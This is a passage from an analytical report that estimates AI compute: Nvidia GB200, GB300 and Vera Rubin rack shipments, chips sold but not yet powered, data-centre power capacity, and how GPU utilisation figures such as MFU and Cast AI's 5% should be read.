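27,300 racks × 182 ≈ 5.0 million H100e

Epoch AI's figure of 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 GPUs by the end of 2025 is 1.4 million higher than the estimate of 2 million. Assembly time could explain much of the difference. At November's rate of about 400,000 GPUs assembled into racks per month, a two-month delay between the sale of a GPU and the shipment of its rack would leave 800,000 GPUs in the supply chain. Eight-GPU servers could account for more of the difference if Epoch AI's categories include them. An estimate of how many of these GPUs customers had received by the end of 2025 should therefore start closer to 2 million than 3.4 million, with the eight-GPU servers added separately.

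Morgan Stanley's earlier forecast was much too high. According to LongPort, the bank expected in September 2024 that annual shipments of GB200 racks would reach 60,000 to 70,000. That total included half-size racks, but even if they made up half of it, the middle of the range would equal about 49,000 full racks, nearly 1.8 times the number that shipped in 2025.

### A faster ramp for the GB300

Nvidia had planned a new circuit board, called Cordelia, for the GB300, which it presented in March 2025. Suppliers had trouble installing Cordelia, so Nvidia returned to Bianca, the board used in the GB200. Technicians can't replace individual GPUs on Bianca, but keeping it let assemblers use the same board, rack and cooling layout they had just spent months learning to build.

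TrendForce had expected the GB300 to need extra testing for its different power and cooling requirements, and forecast a ramp in the fourth quarter of 2025. Dell delivered the first GB300 racks to the cloud company CoreWeave in July (Wang, 2025, *Dell Launches Early AI Infrastructure Offering for Enterprise Demand*). Large shipments were due to begin in September. Factories had already switched to the GB300 in late July and early August, according to Nvidia's *NVDA Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Nvidia called the change "seamless", credited the design the GB300 shares with the GB200, and said output was back to about 1,000 racks a week.

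That rate is hard to reconcile with Morgan Stanley's annual total of 27,300 racks. Morgan Stanley put output at 2,500 racks for January to April and roughly 9,800 for October and November, which leaves about 15,000 for the other six months. If December matched November, factories averaged about 1,900 racks a month from May to September, compared with more than 4,000 a month at Nvidia's rate. Nvidia may count a rack when it ships the parts, while the analysts count finished racks. Nvidia also has an interest in reporting the higher figure.

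In October 2025, TrendForce (2025) lowered its estimate of the year's growth in AI servers, citing "minor delays" to the GB300 and its eight-GPU version, along with export restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip. The GB300's delay of weeks was much shorter than the GB200's delay of two quarters or more.

### Vera Rubin reaches customers

The Vera Rubin NVL72 combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 Vera CPUs. Nvidia says it fits the same rack footprint as the GB300, but its chips, boards and compute trays are new. Each GPU can draw up to 2,300 watts, so the GPUs alone can use 166 kW, more than a whole GB200 rack. IT-Online's *Nvidia opens Vera Rubin architecture to help scale AI factories* (2026) reports that the updated rack standard allows up to 250 kW. Operators can cap each GPU at 1,800 watts, which Nvidia considers the most efficient setting.

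Rubin performs 17,500 teraFLOP/s in dense 8-bit arithmetic, about 3.5 times the GB200's speed, so one GPU equals 8.8 H100e and a rack about 637. But its speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which developers still use for some training, is only 1.6 times the GB200's, and its memory capacity is the same as the GB300's. Nvidia also advertises a 4-bit speed of 50 petaFLOP/s per GPU for inference, but the chip approaches that only when much of the data consists of zeros, and its dense 4-bit speed is 35 petaFLOP/s.

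Nvidia's March press release, *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Opens Agentic AI Frontier* (2026), announced that the Rubin chips were in full production. At the end of May, Nvidia (2026) said the platform was "ramping into full production", which suggests that the March statement covered only the chips. Some investors doubted the schedule, but *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26* (Lee, 2026) reported that server suppliers said shipments would pick up from the third quarter. Shipments began in August, when Nvidia forecast $20 billion of Rubin sales for the quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. Sales came very close to that figure, and Nvidia confirmed in November that the NVL72 had shipped.

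Dividing this revenue by the price of a rack gives a rough count of racks. Morgan Stanley estimates that a Rubin rack costs about $7.8 million and a GB300 rack $4 million, according to Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Rack Priced at $7.8 Million, Double That of Blackwell!* (2026). A Rubin rack would cost about $6.7 million if the customer bought the memory modules itself.

$20 billion ÷ $7.8 million ≈ 2,600 racks

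$20 billion ÷ $6.7 million ≈ 3,000 racks

This equals 185,000 to 215,000 GPUs, or 1.6 to 1.9 million H100e. Adding the 4.1 million estimated for Blackwell brings Nvidia's total for the quarter to 5.7 to 6.0 million H100e, near the top of the earlier range. The count assumes all the revenue came from complete racks at these prices. Nvidia may receive less than the full price of each rack, which would raise the count, while separate sales of Vera CPUs or networking would lower it.

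Fewer finished racks had probably reached customers by the end of October. Foxconn had said it would start mass-producing its new racks in the third quarter and shipping them in the fourth, according to *AI鏈前進OCP 大會展實力* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper udn. Analysts cited in the same report expected only small shipments of Rubin servers in the fourth quarter and large ones in 2027. ASUS described its own fourth-quarter shipments as a volume ramp. As with Blackwell, Nvidia seems to have booked much of its revenue before assemblers finished the racks.

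Installation appears to have become faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia told investors large cloud companies had put Rubin racks into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell racks took. The statement covers Nvidia's largest and best-prepared customers, and racks waiting for a building or electricity can take much longer.

### Rack totals for 2026 and 2027

No full count for 2026 exists yet, and the forecasts differ widely. In December 2025 Morgan Stanley raised its forecast to between 70,000 and 80,000 racks. JPMorgan had put yearly demand at up to 50,000 to 60,000, including half-size racks, according to Wccftech (2025). *NVIDIA's 'Blackwell Ultra' GB300 AI Servers to Lead the AI Infrastructure Race* (Zuhair, 2025) gives up to 60,000 for the GB300 alone, 129% more than in 2025. That implies about 26,000 GB300 racks in 2025, nearly as many as Morgan Stanley counted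 for the GB200 and GB300 together, so the two figures probably come from different estimates.

A more recent forecast supports the lower numbers. In August, TrendForce forecast in *NVIDIA's AI Rack Transition Accelerates; NVL72 Output Value to Exceed US$710 Billion* (2026) that GB300 and Rubin racks will be worth more than $710 billion in 2027, up 214% from 2026. That implies a 2026 value of about $226 billion, or roughly 56,000 racks at the GB300's price of $4 million each.

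Nvidia's revenue leads to a similar estimate. The 1.62 million Blackwell GPUs estimated for August to October 2026 would fill 22,500 racks if none went into smaller servers. ASUS said NVL72 racks made up about 65% of its combined shipments of NVL72 racks and smaller servers in the first half of the year. If that share held across the industry, the quarter's GPUs would fill about 14,600 racks, or 58,000 a year. ASUS is only one maker, so the close agreement between the estimates may be partly luck.

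| Estimate | Racks | GPUs (millions) | H100e (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, Morgan Stanley | 27,300 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 2026, derived from TrendForce's values | about 56,000 | 4.0 | 10 |
| 2026, Morgan Stanley's forecast | 70,000–80,000 | 5.0–5.8 | 13–15 |

The H100e figures for 2026 treat every rack as a GB200 or GB300. Each Rubin rack among them adds another 455 H100e.

For 2027, TrendForce expects the number of NVL72 racks to grow by more than 50%, with the GB300 selling well until the middle of the year and Rubin taking the largest share overall. This is hard to reconcile with its forecast that their value will rise by a factor of 3.14, to $710 billion. With 50% more racks, the average price would have to rise by a factor of 2.1. But TrendForce expects a Rubin rack to cost only about twice as much as a GB300 rack, and many of the racks will still be GB300s. If 60% were Rubin, the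 average price would rise by a factor of about 1.6, and shipments would have to almost double to reach the forecast value. Either TrendForce expects further price increases or "more than 50%" is a cautious lower limit.

Growth of 50% from 56,000 racks would give about 84,000 in 2027, and growth of 96% would give about 110,000. With Rubin at 60%, that would add roughly 38 to 50 million H100e in one year, about as much as all the AI chips sold by September 2026. Most of the increase comes from Rubin's higher 8-bit speed rather than from more racks, so the gain for 16-bit training would be much smaller. Foxconn forecast "high double digit growth" in its rack shipments for 2027 but warned of shortages of chips, memory and other parts, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Foxconn bullish on outlook but warns about supply chain tightness* (2026).

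The racks are also going to a wider group of buyers. TrendForce expects the five largest North American cloud companies to take about 60% of them in 2026, down from 70% in 2025, as CoreWeave and Elon Musk's companies buy more.

### Rack-scale systems from Google, Amazon and AMD

Google linked its TPUs at rack scale before Nvidia did. Amazon now does the same with Trainium3 in its UltraServers, and AMD's version is the Helios rack for its MI450 series. TrendForce, as reported by EMSNow, projected that demand for Google's TPUs would grow nearly 80% in 2026 and that Trainium would account for over 40% of Amazon's AI servers. In a March forecast, TrendForce (2026) put servers with custom chips at 27.8% of all AI server shipments in 2026 and nearly 40% by 2030. Because servers differ greatly in size, these figures cannot be read as shares of computing power. An estimate of the world's AI compute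 based only on NVL72 racks would omit all of these non-Nvidia systems.

### From announcement to volume

The dates for the three Nvidia systems show how long a forecaster should expect to wait for volume shipments. "Volume" here means that assemblers had begun regular large shipments, and deciding when that happened is partly a matter of judgement.

| System | Announced | First deliveries | Volume shipments | Months from announcement to volume |
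|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | March 2024 | About December 2024 | April 2025 | 13 |
| GB300 NVL72 | March 2025 | July 2025 | September 2025 | 6 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | March 2025 | August 2026 | October–December 2026 | 19–21 |

Nvidia presented Rubin in March 2025 as a future product and gave full details only in January 2026, so its long wait does not mean that production went badly. Measured from January, the wait was nine to eleven months, between those of the GB200 and GB300. That is about what one would expect for a system that kept the rack but changed almost everything inside it. A forecaster should therefore ask how much of a design is new before applying an earlier generation's interval to it.

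Nvidia's announcements of "full production" are a poor signal that racks will soon ship in large numbers. The company used the phrase for Blackwell about five months before GB200 racks shipped in volume, and for the Rubin chips at least seven months before Rubin racks did. These delays matter because supply grows quickly. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, a forecast that has the right growth rate but starts six months too early will be about 60% too high.

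The next large redesign is Kyber, a rack that Nvidia plans for 2027 with 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs. Nvidia is counting each die as a GPU, so with four dies to a package the rack would hold 144 packages. Kyber turns the compute trays on their sides and needs an 800-volt direct-current supply, so assemblers and data centres will have to learn new equipment. TrendForce expects Rubin Ultra to make up only a small share of 2027 shipments because its memory and server design are not final. The GB200's history is a better guide to Kyber than the GB300's, and a forecast for 2027 should include very little compute from Kyber.

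## Chips delivered but not yet running

By the end of 2025 chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e, but many of those chips weren't yet running. Owners rarely say how many chips they have waiting, so analysts estimate the number. They either assume a typical delay between sale and first use or compare the power all the chips would need with the power data centres have.

### Estimating from the deployment lag

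The simplest estimate assumes that every chip sits idle for a fixed time after its sale. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* uses a lag of one quarter, so it counts the 16 million H100e sold by the end of September 2025 as running at the end of the year. With a lag of two quarters, the number running falls to about 12 million. Depending on the lag, 4 to 8 million H100e, or 20% to 40% of the total sold, were not yet running.

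Three months may seem too short a delay to idle a fifth of all chips. But the stock grows so quickly that a large part of it is always new. If the stock of chips sold grows by a factor of g each year and the lag is L years, then:

**share not yet running = 1 − g^(−L)**

In the extrapolation for 2026, the stock of chips grows about 2.7 times a year. At that rate, a one-month lag between delivery and deployment leaves 8% of the stock undeployed, a three-month lag leaves 22% and a six-month lag leaves 39%. If the stock grew only 1.5 times a year, a three-month lag would leave 10%. Rapid growth can therefore leave a large share of chips undeployed even without a shortage of power or buildings.

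The same two lags can be applied to the 42 million H100e that makers had sold by the end of September 2026, on the same extrapolation:

| Lag | Running, end of 2025 (million H100e) | Not yet running | Running, end of September 2026 (million H100e) | Not yet running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 16 | 4 (20%) | 33 | 9 (21%) |
| Two quarters | 12 | 8 (40%) | 26 | 16 (38%) |

There is little evidence on how long the lag lasts. The cloud company CoreWeave disclosed in May 2025 that its hardware began earning revenue about three months after delivery. By late 2025 it described the delay as "within weeks". CoreWeave benefits from looking fast, and installing GPUs is its main business, so other owners may well take longer.

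CoreWeave also counts from delivery, whereas sales estimates count from when Nvidia books the revenue, often before assemblers finish the racks. At their late-2025 pace, assemblers would have needed up to 3.5 months to work through the gap of 1.4 million GPUs between Nvidia's sales and finished racks, or perhaps two months if many of the GPUs had gone into eight-GPU servers instead. Installation takes from a few weeks to two months, the figure Nvidia gave for Grace Blackwell racks at large cloud companies. Together, assembly and installation would take roughly three to five and a half months.

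That spans nearly the whole range from one to two quarters, not counting any wait for electricity. It applies only to Nvidia's racks. Google and Amazon also install chips they design themselves, and the delay for those could be quite different.

### Power needed and power available

The other method starts from electricity. Epoch AI puts the facility power for all the chips sold through 2025 at about 30 GW, roughly the peak demand of New York State. It calculated this by multiplying the chips' total rated power, about 12 GW, by 2.5.

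The multiplier comes from a data centre full of GB200 racks, and Epoch AI applies it to every chip, old or new. It may be too high. If the International Energy Agency's figure for the GPUs' share of energy also holds at peak load, it implies a multiplier of only 1.7 to 2.0, and the chips would need 20 to 24 GW.

On Epoch AI's basis, chips needing about 24 GW were running at the end of 2025 if the lag is one quarter, or about 18 GW if it is two. A good count of AI data-centre capacity would show which figure is closer, but the available counts measure such different things that they can't.

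The 7.7 GW of operating AI capacity attributed to Goldman Sachs is far below both numbers. If it covered facility power for the whole world at the end of 2025, three-quarters of all chips would have been without power. OpenAI alone disclosed 1.9 GW at that date, and an internal OpenAI memo put its rival Anthropic at 1.4 GW. That would leave 4.4 GW for everyone else, including Google and Meta, whose own chips would need about 10 GW at full load. But if the 7.7 GW covers only the chips' own power, it should be compared with 12 GW, which would mean 64% of the chips were running. That would fit a lag of just under two quarters between delivery and operation.

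The same ambiguity affects Microsoft's numbers. Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer and committed critic of the AI industry, investigated the company's GPU fleet with the *Guardian* and put it at about 2.2 million chips and 1.993 GW (*Where're All The AI Chips?*, 2026). He could not confirm that this included every GPU Microsoft has for OpenAI. Bloomberg later reported that Microsoft had about 12 GW of capacity, of which only about 2 GW was centred on AI chips.

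The 1.993 GW figure seems to be the power of the 2.2 million chips alone, since it works out to 906 watts per chip. An H100 can draw 700 watts by itself and a GB200 1,200, and Zitron describes the fleet as mostly H100s and H200s with a fair number of GB200s and GB300s. With Epoch AI's ratios, running the chips would take about 4.9 GW of facility power. If Bloomberg's 2 GW also counts only the chips, AI uses about 40% of Microsoft's capacity, rather than the sixth that the two reports appear to agree on.

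Counts based on property deals differ even more. The analytics firm datacenterHawk tracked 15.6 GW of data-centre "absorption" in 2025, up from 6.8 GW the year before, according to RCR Wireless' *Under-supply to over-supply* (2026). The property firm CBRE reported about 2.5 GW of net absorption for 2025, but only for primary markets. DatacenterHawk counts leases, which customers can sign long before a building opens. Since only 1.6% of space in the main US markets was vacant, much of the 15.6 GW must have been in unfinished buildings. Comparing that total with the power that chips need would therefore greatly overstate how much room there was for them.

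Satellite images give a better count of finished buildings. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* reports 65 GW operating in the United States in November 2026 and another 58 GW under construction. Cleanview sells this data. Its figures cover all data centres, including those that run websites and company databases, so they are only an upper limit on AI capacity.

Epoch AI's multiplier implies that a GB300 needs about 1.4 kW of facility power per H100-equivalent of compute. If the chips sold in the first nine months of 2026 needed the same, running all the AI chips sold by the end of September would take about 61 GW worldwide. About 72% of AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States, so the country would need about 44 GW.

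| Assumed lag | US power for AI chips | Share of Cleanview's 65 GW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 GW | 67% |
| One quarter | 35 GW | 54% |
| Two quarters | 28 GW | 43% |

AI is very unlikely to take up two-thirds of US data-centre capacity, and even half seems high, since its share at Microsoft is probably 40% or less. The national share could be higher than Microsoft's because CoreWeave and xAI use nearly all of their capacity for AI. A lower power multiplier would reduce every figure in the table by about 25%. Still, the comparison supports a lag closer to two quarters than to one.

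Construction rates suggest the lag grew during 2026. US developers started building about 5 GW of data-centre capacity in the second quarter of 2025, and much of that would open in the second half of 2026 if construction takes a year or more. The chips sold in the third quarter of 2026 need about 9 GW in the United States alone, or 6 to 7 GW with the lower multiplier. Owners can fit some chips into older buildings or use them to replace retired ones, but if sales keep exceeding new capacity by this much, more chips will sit unused each quarter.

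Missed construction deadlines don't seem to be the main cause of the difficulty. SemiAnalysis disputes claims that half of the US data centres due in 2026 are late. Over six months, its forecast of the capacity hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of the year changed by only about 1%. Its forecast for colocation, where tenants rent space in someone else's building, changed by less than 5%. SemiAnalysis sells the model behind these forecasts, so it has an interest in defending it. Even when construction is on schedule, though, it can be too slow for the number of chips arriving.

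### Reports of chips in storage

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave the best-known account of the problem in late 2025. He said the company was no longer short of chips but of "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and cooling ready, and that he might have chips "sitting in inventory" that he couldn't plug in. The statement is credible because it was awkward for him to make, but he gave no number, so it can't be used to estimate how many chips were idle.

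In October 2026, Business Insider reported on internal emails from August about an Amazon Web Services (AWS) process called Early Rack Receipt. AWS used to take ownership of finished racks when they reached a data centre, but the new process lets it do so before the site is ready. The emails projected about $5 billion of GB300 racks in August and another $3 billion a month "for the foreseeable future", according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On*.

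Some AWS sites had floor space for more racks but no electricity to run them, so finished equipment went to intermediate warehouses. Infobae adds that at least one AWS team had no clear path for moving the incoming racks into data centres. An Amazon spokesperson called it "best business practice" to keep finished hardware close to where the company will install it, and said Amazon had systems to track it. The company denied that AWS lacked an overall deployment plan, but didn't say how much equipment was unused.

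The dollar amounts are expected receipts. They don't establish what suppliers delivered, and still less how much was in a warehouse on any given day, as Báo Mới's *Amazon mua máy chủ AI hàng tỷ USD* points out. Some of the racks may have spent only a few days in storage. The sums can still be converted into hardware with Morgan Stanley's price of about $4 million for a GB300 rack and Nvidia's maximum of 142 kW per rack:

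| Expected receipts | Racks | GPUs | H100e | Rack power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion (August) | 1,250 | 90,000 | 228,000 | 178 MW |
| $3 billion (each later month) | 750 | 54,000 | 137,000 | 107 MW |
| $11 billion (August to October) | 2,750 | 198,000 | 501,000 | 391 MW |

The three months of racks would need about 620 MW of facility power, including power for other IT equipment and cooling. *The AI Industry Is Lying To You*, another article from Zitron's Where's Your Ed At, uses a price of $3 million per rack. That price is for the older GB200, but if Amazon paid that little, the numbers in the table would be a third higher.

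The value of racks in storage depends on how quickly they arrive and how long each one waits. If $3 billion of racks arrives every month, the warehouse holds $6 billion at any time if each rack waits two months, or about $1.4 billion if each waits two weeks. The $11 billion would all have been in storage at the end of October only if suppliers had delivered everything on schedule and Amazon had installed none of it. Even then, the 501,000 H100e would be about 1.2% of all AI compute sold.

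Amazon has a reason to let some chips sit idle, because a company that delays its order until a building is ready may lose its place in the queue. But buying early ties up money in equipment that isn't yet earning anything. Singh reports that Amazon's free cash flow over the 12 months to September was negative $42.4 billion, mainly because of spending on property and equipment. If racks last five years, $5 billion worth of them lose about $83 million in value each month. A buyer would be unlikely to leave them idle for long while demand exceeds supply, but may have to if power isn't available.

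### Zitron's $200 to $300 billion

The largest estimate of stored chips comes from Zitron, who in September 2026 put the value of AI chips in storage or without power across the industry at between $200 billion and $300 billion. He sells subscriptions to a newsletter that is highly critical of the AI industry, so he has an interest in alarming conclusions, just as Nvidia has an interest in reassuring investors. His estimate is still worth testing properly because hardly anyone else has offered a number.

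It draws on a figure of $374 billion for "construction in progress", an accounting line for assets that companies have paid for but not yet put into service. This can include chips in crates, but also half-built data centres, transformers, cooling equipment and racks that technicians are already installing. Chips would have to make up 53% of the total to account for $200 billion, and 80% to account for $300 billion.

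Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a 1 GW AI campus costs about $41 billion, two-thirds of it for IT equipment. If construction in progress had the same mix, it would contain about $250 billion of IT equipment, including some switches, storage and ordinary processors. Buildings probably make up a larger share of construction in progress than of a finished campus, because owners pay for construction first and equipment last. But a company that buys chips well before its buildings are ready would have an unusually large share of equipment. Construction in progress could therefore include $200 billion of chips, though the accounts don't show that it does, and a total of $300 billion would require a mix that is hard to explain.

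Nvidia's revenue allows a separate test. Its data-centre business brought in $89.0 billion in the quarter to July 2026, the latest results when Zitron wrote. Dividing by that gives:

$200 billion ÷ $89.0 billion ≈ 2.2 quarters

$300 billion ÷ $89.0 billion ≈ 3.4 quarters

These quotients assume constant revenue, but Nvidia's was rising by about 20% a quarter, so reaching $300 billion means counting sales from further back. Sales between late July and the date of the estimate, which were larger still, also count. With both adjustments, counting back from 22 September, $200 billion equals Nvidia's total data-centre sales since early March 2026, and $300 billion equals the total since about mid-October 2025. The implied lags are about seven and eleven months.

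A lag of one to two quarters would alone leave about $100 billion to $180 billion of Nvidia's products undeployed at that date. Other makers' chips and the server makers' margins would add to this, so $200 billion is a reasonable estimate for everything sold but not yet running. But Zitron describes the hardware as stored or unpowered, whereas much of an ordinary backlog is being assembled, tested or installed and would exist even if every data centre had spare electricity.

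Zitron's upper figure of $300 billion is also unlikely because it exceeds the value of all the racks built in the period. At $4 million each, it would buy 75,000 GB300 racks. Assemblers shipped about 27,300 NVL72 racks in 2025, and TrendForce's forecast implies that the industry would have added about 42,000 by the end of September 2026. The total is about 69,300, including racks already running. Stored TPUs, eight-GPU servers and networking equipment could account for part of the $300 billion, but not enough to make the figure likely.

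Zitron also writes that buyers "take years to install" Nvidia's GPUs, but his own dollar estimate implies an average wait of less than one year. Some chips may wait much longer if others go straight into service.

At Van Nieuwerburgh's cost figures, $200 billion to $300 billion of IT equipment would fill 7 to 11 GW of AI campuses. US developers started building 38 GW of data-centre capacity of all kinds in the 12 months to October 2026, according to Cleanview. If a backlog of 7 to 11 GW exists, buildings already under construction could absorb it, provided newer chips don't fill them first.

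### Microsoft's added gigawatts

Zitron's argument about stored chips builds on an earlier investigation into whether new data centres were opening at all. In May 2026, he compared Microsoft's statements about its growth with the sites he could find. Nadella said in September 2025 that the company had added 2 GW in a year, and then reported about 1 GW more in each of the next two quarters Zitron examined, for a total of about 4 GW.

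Where's Your Ed At divides the 4 GW by 1.35, to remove cooling and electrical losses, and gets 2.96 GW of IT power. It then equates this with about 284,600 H100s. The division gives:

2.96 GW ÷ 284,600 ≈ 10.4 kW

An H100 draws no more than 0.7 kW, so 10.4 kW is far too much for one GPU, even with its share of the server's other power use, but about right for a complete server with eight GPUs. The article seems to count servers as GPUs. The 2.96 GW would power about 2.3 million H100s, eight times the article's figure.

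This correction weakens the case for a large stock of unpowered chips. Zitron notes that Microsoft apparently bought 450,000 H100s in 2024 and says he can't find data centres to hold even 284,600. At 10.4 kW each, the 450,000 GPUs would need 4.7 GW of IT power, more than all the capacity Microsoft claimed to have added. At the correct 1.3 kW, they need less than 0.6 GW. The capacity Microsoft says it added could support about five times that many chips, though this calculation can't confirm that the capacity exists.

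Zitron has better evidence on that point. He looked up Microsoft's announced projects and land purchases and found few finished buildings. Three sites in North Carolina where work had begun in 2024 were still at or near the start of construction in early 2026. The largest completed sections were at Fairwater, a pair of AI data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta.

For Fairwater, Zitron relies on material that Epoch AI collected. Satellite images showed one building in Wisconsin that appeared to be operating in April 2026 and a second under construction. A permit application listed the first building at 117 MW. Another two buildings, designed for about 719 MW together, were still concrete slabs. In Atlanta, air permits list backup generators of about 2.5 MW each, and Zitron adds up their capacity across three buildings to get 225 MW.

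| Source | Wisconsin | Atlanta | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zitron, from permits gathered by Epoch AI | 117 MW | 225 MW | 342 MW |
| Cleanview, as quoted by Zitron | 400 MW | 350 MW | 750 MW |
| Microsoft's claim for two quarters, all sites | – | – | About 2,000 MW |

The totals for Fairwater differ by a factor of about two. Backup generators are an indirect measure of capacity, since an operator can install spares or leave part of the load without backup. Zitron also rejects Epoch AI's capacity estimate for the Wisconsin site, because Epoch put xAI's Colossus 1 data centre at 425 MW and he puts it at around 300 MW. But even Cleanview's higher figures are well under half of what Microsoft said it had added in the two quarters.

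The rest could be in places that a search of announced projects would miss. Microsoft rents capacity from other companies, and Zitron himself notes that it provides 67% of CoreWeave's revenue. It can also expand existing sites. More importantly, Nadella spoke of Microsoft's "overall footprint", which includes data centres for ordinary processors. The company said it was on track to double that footprint in two years. Adding 1 GW a quarter for eight quarters would double a footprint of 8 GW, and Bloomberg's figure of 12 GW in September 2026 would be halfway from 8 GW to 16 GW. The claim of 1 GW a quarter is consistent with Microsoft's other numbers if it covers all kinds of computing.

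Zitron calls this misleading, and he has a point. Investors who heard about a new gigawatt every quarter during an AI boom could easily have assumed it was for AI. In May he asked Microsoft whether the capacity was active and earning revenue, and got no answer. An analyst should not count Microsoft's gigawatt a quarter as power for GPUs, or treat the part Zitron couldn't find as proof of chips in storage.

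### How many chips are waiting

The evidence as a whole supports a lag of one to two quarters, which means 9 to 16 million of the 42 million H100e sold by September 2026 were not yet running. Assembly and installation times suggest the middle of that range, and the power comparison suggests the upper half. A reasonable single estimate is about 30%, or 12 to 13 million H100e. With that estimate, the useful-compute formula would use 0.70 for the share of chips running instead of the illustration's 0.80, and useful compute would be an eighth lower.

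The number of these chips stuck for lack of electricity is much less certain. Amazon's emails account for at most half a million H100e by the end of October. If each of the five hyperscalers had that many in storage, which is only a supposition, the total would be 2.5 million, or 6% of all chips sold. The true number could be several times higher and still be consistent with the power figures, but no public document gives a count.

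Two disclosures would narrow the range considerably. Owners could split construction in progress into chips and everything else, which would replace Zitron's guess with an audited number. They could also report each quarter the IT power of their accelerators in service, separately from the rest of their data centres. For Amazon, the average number of days a rack spends in Early Rack Receipt would be enough to convert $3 billion a month into the value of the racks at that stage at any one time.

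## Chips that are running but underused

A chip that is installed in a data centre and powered can still do far less work than its speed allows. Published utilisation figures for such chips range from 5% to 93%, largely because "utilisation" can refer to at least three different measures.

### Occupancy, "GPU utilisation" and MFU

Most engineers see the "GPU utilisation" figure reported by Nvidia's standard monitoring command, nvidia-smi. Unlike occupancy or MFU, it measures the share of time in which any program is running on the chip, however little of the chip the program uses.

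An A100 has 108 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the units that do the arithmetic. *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, a paper by Princeton researchers, points out that a job using only one of them can still show 100% utilisation. The paper uses another Nvidia counter, SM activity, which would show about 1% in that case. SM activity still counts an SM as busy while it waits for data from memory, so it can be much higher than MFU.

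Suppose one chip has the following day:

| Measure | What it counts | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy | Hours with a job assigned | 20 of 24 hours | 83% |
| "GPU utilisation" | Hours with any program running on the chip | 18 of 24 hours | 75% |
| MFU | Useful arithmetic, converted to hours at peak speed | 6 of the job's 20 hours | 30% |

The chip did 25% of the work it could have done that day, which is its occupancy multiplied by its MFU. Multiplying by the 75% as well would give 19%, which is too low because the MFU already accounts for the two hours when the job held the chip without running anything.

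Google divides the losses on its TPUs slightly differently. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025) separates scheduling goodput, runtime goodput and program goodput. Scheduling goodput falls when the chips a job needs are not all available at once. Runtime goodput falls when a job loads data slowly or saves its progress inefficiently, and program goodput falls when the code itself is slower than it could be. MFU measured over all the time a job holds its chips combines runtime and program goodput, so it can't show an operator which one to fix.

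For a training run, MFU is easy to estimate from a few numbers:

**MFU ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens ÷ (chips × peak FLOP/s × seconds)**

The 6 is the two FLOP per parameter for the forward pass plus four for the backward pass. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, using 10,000 H100s for 20 days (1.73 million seconds). The H100's 16-bit peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s.

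Arithmetic needed: 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Arithmetic possible: 10⁴ × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 1.73 × 10⁶ = 1.71 × 10²⁵ FLOP

MFU: 6.0 × 10²⁴ ÷ 1.71 × 10²⁵ ≈ 35%

If crashes and restarts took up three of the 20 days, a developer who excluded those three days would report 41% instead of the 35% that the useful-compute formula requires.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, the parameter count in the formula should be the number used per token. If the model in the example had a trillion parameters but used 100 billion per token, entering the trillion would give an impossible MFU of 350%. For inference, the formula uses a 2 instead of the 6.

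### Cast AI's figure of 5%

The most widely quoted figure for idle GPUs comes from Cast AI, which sells cloud automation software. Its 2026 report covers companies that use Kubernetes, an open-source system for assigning programs to machines, on the Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds. In data from January 2025 to April 2026, their average GPU utilisation was 5%. Knowles (2026), in *Cast AI report finds 5% GPU use in Kubernetes clusters*, puts the sample at 23,000 clusters.

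Cast AI says its 5% utilisation figure means that organisations have about 20 times as much GPU capacity as their workloads consume at any moment, so the figure measures activity. It is very unlikely to be MFU, which would require knowing the size of every customer's models. The report also uses "utilisation" in a second sense. In one example, utilisation rises from about 100% to between 200% and 300% after several programs start sharing each GPU. A chip can't be active more than 100% of the time, so this must be the number of GPUs that programs request divided by the number provided. The same fleet could have 100% utilisation in this sense and 5% in the first.

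Utilization figures also depend on whether they are averaged across clusters or across GPUs. Suppose 99 clusters have four GPUs each and run at 4.5%, while one has 136 GPUs and runs at 49%. The average cluster runs at 5%, but the average GPU runs at 16%. Cast AI describes its figure as an average across clusters, so small clusters with low utilization may have pulled it down. The Princeton data show a similar effect. Half of all jobs averaged less than 5% SM activity, but the cluster averaged 29%. Large jobs held a disproportionate share of the GPU time.

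Cast AI's best cases are much higher. One organisation reached 49% on its H200s, in a cluster of 136 GPUs, and 30% on its H100s. In *2026 State of Kubernetes Resource Optimization*, Gil (2026) attributes the gap between 49% and 5% almost entirely to technique. Gil is president of Cast AI, which sells the technique. The cluster shows that 49% is possible, but GPUs are far easier to keep busy when demand is steady day and night than when users all arrive in the afternoon.

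Cast AI collected all the data before the companies turned on its automation, so the 5% may describe those companies fairly. But they are not typical owners of AI chips. Businesses that seek cost-saving software probably waste more than others. The sample also leaves out specialised clouds such as CoreWeave and the fleets that Google and Meta run for their own products, although the five hyperscalers own 71% of the world's AI compute. At 5% utilisation, a GPU that rents for $4.50 an hour costs $90 for each hour of use. A developer that spends billions of dollars a year on computing would notice that expense, though a business with a few GPUs might not.

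Some press reports ignored these limits. TechRadar's *5% utilization is a math fail* extended the finding to "most AI GPUs". Blockworks' *The machines that wait* applied it to data-centre GPUs in general, then described a cryptocurrency project that would rent out idle ones.

### Independent measurements

Low utilisation is an old problem. It was pervasive and could be fixed with small changes to code or scripts, according to a 2024 Microsoft study mentioned by Blockworks. A review of production clusters at Alibaba, SenseTime, Microsoft and other companies, cited in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, put typical GPU utilisation at 25% to 50%, which is five to ten times Cast AI's average.

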